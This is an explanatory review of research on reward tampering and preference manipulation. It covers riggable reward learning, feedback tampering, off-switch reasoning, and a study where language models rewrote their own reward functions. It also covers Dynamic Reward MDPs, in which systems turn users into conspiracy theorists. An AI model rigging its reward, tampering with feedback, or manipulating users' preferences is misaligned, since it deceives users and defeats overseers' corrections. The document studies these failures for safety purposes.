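*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. Developers usually fit a reward model to judgements they have already collected, but this agent's actions affect which judgements it receives. It may therefore earn more by obtaining an easier reward function than by doing well under a harder one. In one example, a child asks one parent whether she should become a banker or a doctor, and the answer permanently fixes her reward function. She gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because a banker's rewards are easier to earn.

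### One learning rule, three priors

There are four possible worlds: both parents say "banker" (BB), both say "doctor" (DD), the mother says "banker" and the father "doctor" (BD), or the reverse (DB). The child's prior is the probability she gives each world before she asks. Her learning rule is always to accept the answer she gets, but her control over the result depends on her prior.

If BB and DD each have probability 1/2, her parents are certain to agree. Asking either parent tells her which world she is in, and she can't change which one it is. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable because the reward function depends only on facts about the world.

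If all four worlds have probability 1/4, each parent is equally likely to give either answer. She can't raise her chance of hearing "banker" by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when her parents disagree, her career depends on which one she asks.

If she knows she is in BD, the process is riggable, because she will become a banker if she asks her mother and a doctor if she asks her father. She therefore picks her own reward function while appearing to take advice. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a program that earns reward when a user enters the correct password, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password while asking for it.

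To state the definitions exactly, let h be the complete record of the agent's actions and observations, μ a world, ξ the prior, and ρ the learning process, which gives each reward function R a probability once the record is complete. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to the reward functions in each world such that, for every R and h,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

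The record then matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in.

For the weaker property, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by P(R | h, ρ). The process is unriggable if, after any partial record h_m, the sum

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. In words, nothing the agent does can change the reward function it will end up with on average.

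The prior that gives each world probability 1/4 passes the second test and fails the first. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain equally likely and the banker's reward function becomes certain, so η would have to give that function probability 1 in BD. If the father says "doctor", BD and DD remain and the doctor's reward function becomes certain, so η would have to give that function probability 1 in BD as well, but η can't give probability 1 to both functions in the same world.

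### Losing on purpose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. On heads it plays white, with a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black, with a reward of 1 if white does not win. Before the flip, the agent may choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has probability 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap and then lose on purpose. Unriggability constrains only the average reward function, and the swap doesn't change that average, even though it gives the agent the wrong goal for whichever side it plays.

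A riggable agent may choose an action that yields less reward under every reward function it could learn. Suppose the child knows that she is in BD, and that asking her mother reduces her reward by 1 whichever career she ends up in. Under the banker's reward function, asking her mother yields 9 and asking her father yields 10. Under the doctor's, asking her mother yields 0 and asking her father yields 1. Asking her father is better under both functions. But if she asks him she will be a doctor with a reward of 1, and if she asks her mother she will be a banker with a reward of 9, so she asks her mother.

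Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also prove that relabelling can make any riggable process produce such a loss. Relabelling replaces the original reward functions with others in a way that preserves weighted averages. A given riggable agent may never accept a guaranteed loss, but the structure of its learning rule doesn't prevent it from doing so.

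Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and a further theorem gives a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly defined on a larger set of worlds, with the same probabilities for every observation and the same average reward function after every complete record. An agent would behave identically under either. This equivalence offers only limited reassurance. With four equally likely worlds, the paper's replacement process assigns the function 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D to BB, 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B to DD, and an equal mixture of the two careers to BD and DB. When the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and their functions average to R_B. Formally, the child has learned a fact about the world, but the fact concerns strange mixtures of careers that neither parent had in mind. The chess agent's uninfluenceable equivalent also throws the game.

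### Asking what somebody would have said

Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't affect that function. If it is told to maximise whichever function is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. The paper's repair corresponds to a third instruction, which is to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but this doesn't change what would have been there otherwise.

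Formally, the designer picks a default policy π and defines

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

For each world, this method takes the records that the default policy would have produced and the reward functions that the original rule would have learned from them. The agent then maximises the resulting reward function and may use any policy to do so. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

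Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The father stands one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Money lies to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent may ask neither parent, in which case its reward function stays at the average of the banker's and the doctor's. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct even if the agent never asks. The agents learned by trial and error, and the figures below are the values of the best policies.

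| Prior | Standard agent, by its own reward | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD certain | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| DD certain | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four worlds equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| BB or DD, equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When BD is certain, the standard agent walks to the mother and back for an answer it could already predict, because only asking sets its reward function. When DD is certain, it avoids asking because either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it with the smaller reward. It stays undecided and takes the money, which is worth 5 under the averaged reward function. When all four worlds are equally likely, it asks the father because he is closer, and fetches the wrong object whenever the parents disagree.

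The third row's scores depend on counting the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer counted instead, the standard agent would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent, still following the mother, would score 2.25. The second row is stronger evidence for the repair because the parents agree there, so the standard agent is wrong by either parent's answer.

### What the repair takes for granted

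Someone therefore has to specify in advance whose word counts and what default applies. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to get a lot right beforehand, including the meaning of "asking" and "parent". If the agent may count any adult in the house as a parent, it can again choose whom to ask. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to correct later.

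An uninfluenceable learning process can also produce a bad reward function. An agent whose reward is always the number of five-star reviews can't influence which function it maximises, but it can still raise that number by pestering customers for reviews.

The repair works well when a user's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If she would have stopped wanting meat anyway, the prediction of what she would have said includes that change. It works badly when her values are still forming and the agent helps form them. Suppose a tutoring system gives a girl geometry lessons and she comes to love the subject. A counterfactual tutor would keep serving the preferences she would have had without the lessons, which might have included less geometry. It would treat this welcome influence the same way as manipulation. The problem grows with time, since after ten years the real pupil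 and the imagined one may have different friends and jobs, and nobody can ask the imagined one whether the predictions about her are right.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) notes that a counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. For example, a woman may tell a cleaning robot that she cares about a vase only after seeing the robot knock against it. If the robot had stayed in its cupboard, she would have said nothing, so the counterfactual reward function leaves the vase out.

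### Tampering with feedback

Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" to mean an agent influencing how people train or update its reward function. In their gridworld, a user wants diamonds moved to a goal area and no rocks. The agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, but walking past the user corrects it. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives sets both to +1 and collects everything.

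One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function to raise its future rewards. There are two ways to build such an agent. If it takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid her, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. The second design lets people change their minds, but the agent cannot prepare for such changes, so it may break something today that its user will value tomorrow.

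An agent that is unsure what its user wants can prepare for several possible answers. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning and count assistance games as an example.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that must act on a person's behalf while initially uncertain about her payoffs. The reward function has parameters θ, and the assistant starts with a prior over θ. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind the design, including that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about those preferences.

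If θ is fixed, learning it is like learning any other fact. The assistant's estimate will move as evidence d comes in, but its average over all the evidence it might see is the same under every policy π:

Σ_d P(d | π) E[θ | d, π] = E[θ].

The process is uninfluenceable, so the assistant can't gain by steering its beliefs towards an easier reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent has no reason to influence the user's feedback except to make it more informative. This assumes that the feedback affects nothing except through the agent's own actions and carries no information about anything else.

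Suppose an assistant could book a walking holiday for its user. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she values the trip at 5 and a 0.4 probability that she values it at −5. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If she decides for herself and makes no mistakes, she will go only if she values the trip at 5, so letting her decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 = 3. The assistant does best by leaving the choice to her because it is uncertain what she wants. The same reasoning gives a robot a reason to let a person switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that this reason weakens if the robot is very sure what the person wants and knows she is irrational, while a robot that is too unsure defers so often that it is of little use.

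Suppose the assistant can first show her mountain films for a month, after which she is certain to value the trip at 5. If θ represents what she wanted before the films, showing them and then booking is still worth 1, and deferring is still best. If the reward depends on what she wants when the trip takes place, showing the films and booking is worth 5, more than the 3 from deferring. The assistant's uncertainty about her preferences then no longer protects her, because the assistant can remove it by changing those preferences. Counting only her original preferences would block this plan, but the assistant would also keep acting on them if she came to love walking for reasons of her own.

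The assistant may also wrongly treat her preferences as fixed. It would then take her enthusiasm after the films as evidence that she had always liked mountains. To avoid this, it needs a correct account of how films affect what people say. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent can't learn this account from its data because it never observes θ. The designer has to supply it. The usual assumption that people choose approximately in line with their preferences does not hold for feedback the agent has tampered with.

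Some recent work lets preferences vary. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the person a separate preference θ(t) in each round. The whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so preferences can drift for outside reasons, but the assistant is assumed unable to change them. The Dynamic Reward MDPs of Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption, which requires deciding which of the person's successive preferences the assistant should serve.

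Computation is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Earlier experiments with assistance games used around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, but the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10^400.

Even when an operator's preferences are fixed, an assistant may still manipulate her. *Human Control* (2023) describes an operator who wants one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the assistant manipulates her, her request goes up by one, with 2 becoming 0. An assistant that knows this can subtract one to recover what she wants, so it loses no information by manipulating her. But if she is immune to manipulation and asks for what she wants, subtracting one gives her the wrong action every time. The policy the assistant adopts depends on its prior about the kind of operator it faces.

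*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers people and assistants who each see only part of the situation. It cites a result that assistants may then benefit from tampering with what people observe. It shows that giving the person more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less. Fickinger and colleagues warn that people who share an assistant may also mislead it, much as annotators may misreport their rankings to a reward model.

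### Evidence from language models

This question matters in practice for chatbots because their reward models are usually fitted to comparisons of the chatbot's own answers. The process is riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, since a chatbot that gave different answers could end up with a different reward function. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested how much a model's answers can influence its reward function. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were worse and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

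When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the version without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. Yet in 41.21 percent of its comparisons used to train the reward model, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in only 0.12 percent. Human annotators' comparisons had a similar imbalance, 36.05 percent against 1.31 percent. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's comparisons preferred the "AI" version of otherwise similar answers in 76.9 percent of cases. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19 percent to nearly all of them.

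Only part of this increase came from a distorted reward function. The keyword "AI" also became more common when the researchers generated up to 16 answers and picked the best using independent reward models that did not favour it, because the answers containing it were better. For a cleaner test, they took two other language models, for which the keyword had no link with quality, and trained them with a reward model fitted to the skewed comparisons. The resulting increases were much smaller but did come from the reward function, with the keyword rate rising from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in one model and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in the other.

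Repeatedly refitting the reward model to new answers suppressed the keyword by the fifth round, but answer quality also improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between the keyword and quality, and they leave open whether anything similar arises in ordinary training. Their model needed no incentive to tamper and no awareness of being in training, so a design that removes only the incentive, like the second of Everitt and colleagues' two agents, would not prevent this kind of influence.

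Evidence of deliberate tampering is thinner. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In less than 1 percent of cases, the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. Neither retraining them not to game the tasks nor harmlessness training eliminated this behavior. The review calls the evidence weak and notes that such training conditions may not arise naturally. Hahm and colleagues add that the files the models edited played no part in their actual training.

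In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study developers who alternate between training a chatbot and refitting its reward model to judgements of its latest answers. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed during each round. A chatbot trained to anticipate the refitting would maximise the current reward plus a second term, which measures how producing an answer now would shift the reward model later. Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving this term out lets the chatbot exploit the reward model's errors, and that refitting can then reinforce those errors. They report that adding an approximation of the term prevented this in small simulations and in training the language model Llama-3.2-1B. Their conclusion seems at first to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues.

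In Gauthier and colleagues' analysis, an agent behaves better when it accounts for its influence on its own reward function. This is because they assume that people's judgements come from a fixed true utility function. If the reward model overrates an answer, giving that answer leads people to judge it, which lowers the reward model's score for it. The added term, which accounts for this influence, therefore makes the chatbot avoid such answers. If its answers could also change what people value, the same term would give it a reason to make people easier to please.

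## An assistant whose user changes her mind

Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. Whichever request the assistant follows, it disobeys the other.

Carroll and colleagues begin with this example, then consider what happens if the assistant can influence what Alice wants. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and supports her when she goes back to fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified.

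Always obeying the latest instruction doesn't solve the problem. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who can't hold themselves to a plan and ask somebody else to enforce it, as Alice does in her first request. An assistant that gives in the first time she is hungry fails to enforce her plan, but one that never gives in will keep refusing her burgers even after her doctor allows them.

### A decision model with several reward functions

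The Dynamic Reward MDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has five parts, written (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ):

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ the person can be in, each a combination of preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
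- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Influence enters the model here, because θ′ can depend on a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives a step when she is in cognitive state θ. There is one such reward function for each θ.

An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has only one member.

Each reward function scores every possible step, including those that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. The worried Alice can therefore score a burger that the carefree Alice will eat, and the carefree Alice can score the salads that the worried Alice ate. Every step then has several scores, and a designer has to decide which to use.

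A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all H steps. Sometimes one policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, and the designer can use it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the model normatively ambiguous. The designer must then make a value judgement, expressed as a utility function U(ξ) that scores the complete record ξ of world states, cognitive states and actions.

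Expressing U as an ordinary fixed reward function may require a state that records the whole history, and the researchers leave open when a shorter summary would be enough. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) addresses a closely related question. Its method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the decision-maker is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after one more step. This can make the best policy easier to compute, but the method assumes that the ranking of histories is known, and in Alice's case the designer doesn't know it.

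### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but a system that shows him some turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state. He scores each step as follows:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

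Never showing Bob conspiracy theories gives the highest total reward under natural Bob's reward function (10H over H steps), while always showing them gives the highest total under influenced Bob's (100H). No policy is optimal under both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the reward function Bob has at that step. He starts in his natural state, so the first influencing step scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, influencing him throughout totals −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, while doing nothing totals 10H. Influence scores 0 against 20 over two steps, 100 against 30 over three, and 800 against 100 over ten. For three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The kitchen assistant followed the same rule when it served coffee until its user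 formed a habit.

One defence of this result is that Bob gains far more as a conspiracy theorist than he loses by becoming one. This works only if a person's scores can be added up over time and 100 points from influenced Bob mean as much as 100 from natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that both assumptions are contested. Each Bob must also report his scores without trying to affect the outcome. If natural Bob knew that the system would run for ten steps, he could score the first influencing step below −800, which would make inaction the better policy. Influenced Bob could then double his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

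Real-time reward can even favour a policy that the person rejects in every cognitive state. In an example from the paper's appendix, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and scores them at 25 and 20 once the system has influenced her. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Over ten steps, inaction totals 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because she scores both options higher once influenced. Some people would accept the influence if higher scores meant that she was happier. The researchers reply that an AI system should respect a person's reward functions when they all agree.

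### Holding on to the first preferences

A natural fix, called initial reward, is to score every step by the reward function the person had at the start. The system then gains nothing by raising the scores she would give later, because it never uses them. Initial reward protects natural Bob, since the best policy is to leave him alone.

It works less well if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when somebody measured his preferences. The best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he recovers, to turn him back, even though he now wants the system to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapt the term from value lock-in, in which advanced AI fixes the values of a whole society, and apply it to one person's interactions with one system. For example, a therapy chatbot might learn a patient's reward function while he still endorses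 unhealthy patterns of thought. If its developers then train it to maximise that function over long conversations, it may encourage those patterns even if he would later have questioned them.

Optimizing initial reward can also change the preferences it is meant to protect. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. He would dislike being a poet. His initial reward function gives a poet's life a high score, so the best policy is to get him writing and then keep encouraging him. The reward function he has as a poet scores each step at −10. Changing this to −1,000 would not change the policy, because the assistant uses only the reward function he had before he tried being a poet.

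In another of the paper's examples, which the researchers admit is less plausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three, and he will then drink two, as he originally wanted. His score rises from −1 to 0 under his original reward function, but it is −5 under his new one, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

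The assistant could instead make a new plan at every step, using whatever reward function the person has at that moment. Of the designs by Everitt and colleagues, this is essentially the one that accepts corrections. It would stop encouraging Derek once he disliked being a poet, but if giving up poetry revived his ambition, it would start again. It would obey Alice's latest instruction, so she couldn't rely on it to hold her to her diet. And if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one.

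### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, r_t(θ) is the score that the reward function for cognitive state θ gives to step t. The person's first and last cognitive states are θ_0 and θ_H, and P₀ is a probability under the inaction policy. The last two columns show the best policy over three or more steps when Bob starts in his natural state and when Derek starts out ambitious.

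| Objective | What the system maximises, on average | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_t) | Influence him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_H) | Influence him | Influence him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_0) | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P₀(θ_t = θ) r_t(θ) | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_t), using only policies that do not change the probabilities of cognitive states | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
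| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t) for the current step only | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Privileged reward | Σ_t r_t(θ*), for one chosen state θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single total; no reward function may score the policy below inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Final reward relies on hindsight instead, since people often refine their views of what they wanted. But it counts only the person's last judgement, which the system can influence. Natural Bob looks back and gives the step 10, while influenced Bob gives it 100, so the system gets more reward by influencing him even after a single step. Derek's assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, apparently so that he is ambitious when he looks back and approves of a life he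 was unhappy living.

Natural-shifts reward uses the reward functions that the person would have had at each step without the system. Like the counterfactual repair proposed by Armstrong and colleagues, it avoids lock-in by allowing for preference changes that the system doesn't cause, but it does not reward improving a person's preferences. It also gives the wrong result for Derek. He would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so it evaluates every step with his ambitious reward function, and the assistant pushes him into poetry.

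The constrained version of real-time reward prevents influence directly by allowing only policies that leave every sequence of cognitive states exactly as probable as it would be under inaction. Among these, it picks the one with the highest real-time reward. The constraint rules out welcome influence as well as manipulation, and in most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy left.

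A myopic system ignores all later steps, so it has no reason to accept a low score now in order to change someone's preferences for later reward. It doesn't influence natural Bob because the first influencing step scores −100 and inaction scores 10. However, myopia doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, such as a recommender system's use of misleading headlines. Derek's ambitious self gives a high score to the first step towards poetry, so a myopic assistant also encourages him.

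With privileged reward, the designer chooses one cognitive state θ* and uses its reward function throughout. θ* might be the person's state without her cognitive biases, or that of an ideal observer, whom the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952 as knowing and perceiving everything. The objective is fine if the designer chooses well, but no developer can ask an omniscient Alice what she wants. Even a well-informed θ* can lead to Derek's problem, where pursuing a person's aims turns him into someone who rejects them.

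Developers may be using one of these objectives without ever having considered them. According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements resembles final reward if each word or part of a word counts as a step, because annotators judge an answer after reading all of it. If each answer counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. Both comparisons need strong assumptions, such as that the system can tell which cognitive state a person is in and that everyone's cognitive state changes according to the same rules. Without them, the learned reward function mixes many people's judgements in many cognitive states. The researchers treat this mixture as a privileged reward function, though nobody chose it deliberately.

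### Why ParetoUD often permits only inaction

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the researchers' own attempt to allow some influence without having to say which preferences are legitimate. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when the reward function for θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where π_noop is the inaction policy. In words, the person must judge the policy to be at least as good as inaction from every cognitive state she could reach. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD accepts those that are Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy does at least as well by every reward function and better by at least one. The test never compares one reward function's scores with another's, so it doesn't matter whether 100 points mean the same to both Bobs.

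ParetoUD does permit action in some cases. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can encourage either career or do nothing. After entering either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but would still think being stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits encouraging either career and rules out doing nothing. It doesn't determine which career to encourage, so Taylor's working life could depend on an arbitrary tie-break.

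Natural Bob scores inaction at 10 per step and each influencing step 110 points lower. Any policy that influences him therefore fails the test, however much influenced Bob would gain. In general, if even one reachable reward function ranks inaction strictly above everything else, inaction is the only policy that ParetoUD permits.

The test also becomes harder to pass as the number of reachable states grows. Θ includes states that only manipulation would produce, so being able to manipulate people in more ways may reduce the number of ways a system is permitted to help them. Suppose natural Bob would like help learning Spanish, but a conspiracy-theorist Bob would think the lessons were indoctrination and rate them below inaction. ParetoUD then forbids the lessons, even if the system would never turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

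*Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the model, concludes that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality", and that designers also need a way to evaluate preference change. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is very conservative, and suggest that if no action passes its test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

ParetoUD can also permit too much. In the water example, it allows the assistant to make the man anxious, because all his reward functions rate this policy at least as highly as inaction. The researchers mark this result as hard to assess. It arises because R_θ(s, a, s′) scores situations and actions but doesn't take the person's next cognitive state, θ′, as an input. The man's original reward function can reflect a dislike of being frightened, since that is an action, but not directly a dislike of becoming an anxious person.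 The researchers suggest that future versions of the model could let reward functions score changes from one reward function to another, so that Derek could say whether he wants to become somebody who hates poetry.

### Parfit and Pettigrew on changing selves

The example of Derek adapts one from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit considers someone who, when he was young, most wanted to be a poet. His wish did not depend on his still having it later. Now that he no longer wants this, it is hard to believe that the old wish gives him a reason to write poems. Yet people regularly save money for desires they don't have yet. If future desires count and past ones don't, something should explain the difference.

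Parfit discusses two theories of rational action. On the present-aim theory, a person should act on the aims she has now, without giving special weight to those she will have later. On the self-interest theory, she should do what will be best for her in the long run. Carroll and colleagues compare the present-aim theory to their initial reward objective, perhaps with a new plan at every step. They find no clear counterpart to the self-interest theory among their objectives, because "best in the long run" doesn't specify which of her reward functions should decide what is best.

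Parfit also doubted that people could in practice assess their lives from outside time, since they make every assessment at some particular moment. But an AI assistant isn't one of Alice's successive selves, so its designer can at least try to take all of them into account when choosing its objective.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person making her own decisions should give weights to the utility functions of her past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest weighted average utility. Some philosophers, including L. A. Paul, have argued that decisions that change the self have no rational basis.

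Applying Pettigrew's proposal to Bob means giving weight w to his natural reward function and 1 − w to the influenced one. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores −100w + 100(1 − w) per step, and doing nothing scores 10w − 100(1 − w). With equal weights, these come to 0 and −45, so the system should show them. The influenced function determines this result because its scores for the two actions differ by 200 points, while the natural function's differ by only 110. Doing nothing scores higher only if w is above 200/310, or about 0.65.

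The outcome therefore depends on the weights, which Bob's scores don't determine. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but raise two difficulties. If a person reassesses her weights at every decision, she may keep abandoning her plans. It is also unclear how to separate her weights from her utility function, since natural Bob's scores may already reflect what he thinks of being a happy conspiracy theorist. An AI system that can change Bob's preferences adds a further problem, because it can probably also change the weights he gives to his different selves.

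Pettigrew has also written about nudges, which are attempts by institutions to steer people's choices. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgement afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing people's judgement, and suggested requiring that they approve of the nudge both before and after it. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's condition from single nudges to whole policies, and from two moments to every cognitive state a person could reach.

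### How much the examples prove

All these examples are very small, but Carroll and colleagues reply that they only need to prove that failures exist, which small examples can do. Anyone who claims that initial reward is always safe has to explain what happens to Derek. But the examples can't show how often such failures occur, and some depend heavily on the numbers. If influenced Bob scored conspiracy theories at 10 instead of 100, real-time reward would never favour influencing him, because the system could not make up for the first −100.

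The researchers also describe a more concrete case in *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. At first the player enjoys only delivering plates, but each onion she delivers moves her halfway towards caring only about onions. Since a soup takes more onions than plates, a player who enjoys delivering onions gets more enjoyment from each soup. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and delivers onions. A robot that maximises initial reward has an incentive to keep her from ever delivering an onion, even when doing so would be convenient for her and raise their score. The researchers chose the rule for how her tastes change, so the case shows what influence might look like but not whether real players would respond this way.

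The model also assumes that the designer knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change. In practice, she would have to estimate them from data. The researchers argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because even a designer with perfect knowledge would have to decide which preferences to serve. That seems right on the question of principle, but choosing an objective for a real product would still require evidence about how its users' preferences respond to it.

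Another objection is that there may be no such thing as inaction, which natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on. Researchers who study how social media platforms amplify content have used several baselines, including a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all. Even Alice's assistant has no obvious baseline. If inaction means it ignores her request for fast food, then doing nothing favors the earlier Alice. If it means she has no assistant, she orders the food herself, and the later Alice gets her way. Carroll and colleagues respond that developers should be especially cautious about influence where the baseline is hard to define. This advice is reasonable, but ParetoUD guarantees only that the system scores at least as well as the chosen baseline under every reward function, which is easy to achieve if the baseline is poor.

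The most serious difficulty for a general formula comes from the researchers' own example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100. Apart from the labels, this example is identical to Bob's. Many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the scores and the transition probabilities gives the same answer in both cases, so by these people's judgment it is wrong in one of them.

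This argument depends on readers having different intuitions about Bob and Diana. The researchers themselves rate leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, since she may have good reason not to want to be bothered. Readers who think the trainer should respect her wishes can treat both cases alike and keep a single formula.

Those who do see a difference might say that the model leaves out the cause of each change. Bob's beliefs change because a system feeds him falsehoods, whereas Diana's mood changes because she exercises. If a designer added this to the description of each case, U(ξ) could treat deception and exercise differently. Carroll and colleagues answer that including everything relevant would be very hard. A social media feed may influence its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and the designer would have to decide in advance which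 ways of changing a person's mind are acceptable in each area.

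## Recommender systems that change what their users want

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or articles each user sees. Traditional systems show whatever the user seems most likely to click next. A growing number of systems instead use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement, measured by clicks, likes or viewing time, over a long series of recommendations. Carroll and colleagues point out that each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so such a system in effect maximises real-time reward. This is the objective that favoured turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

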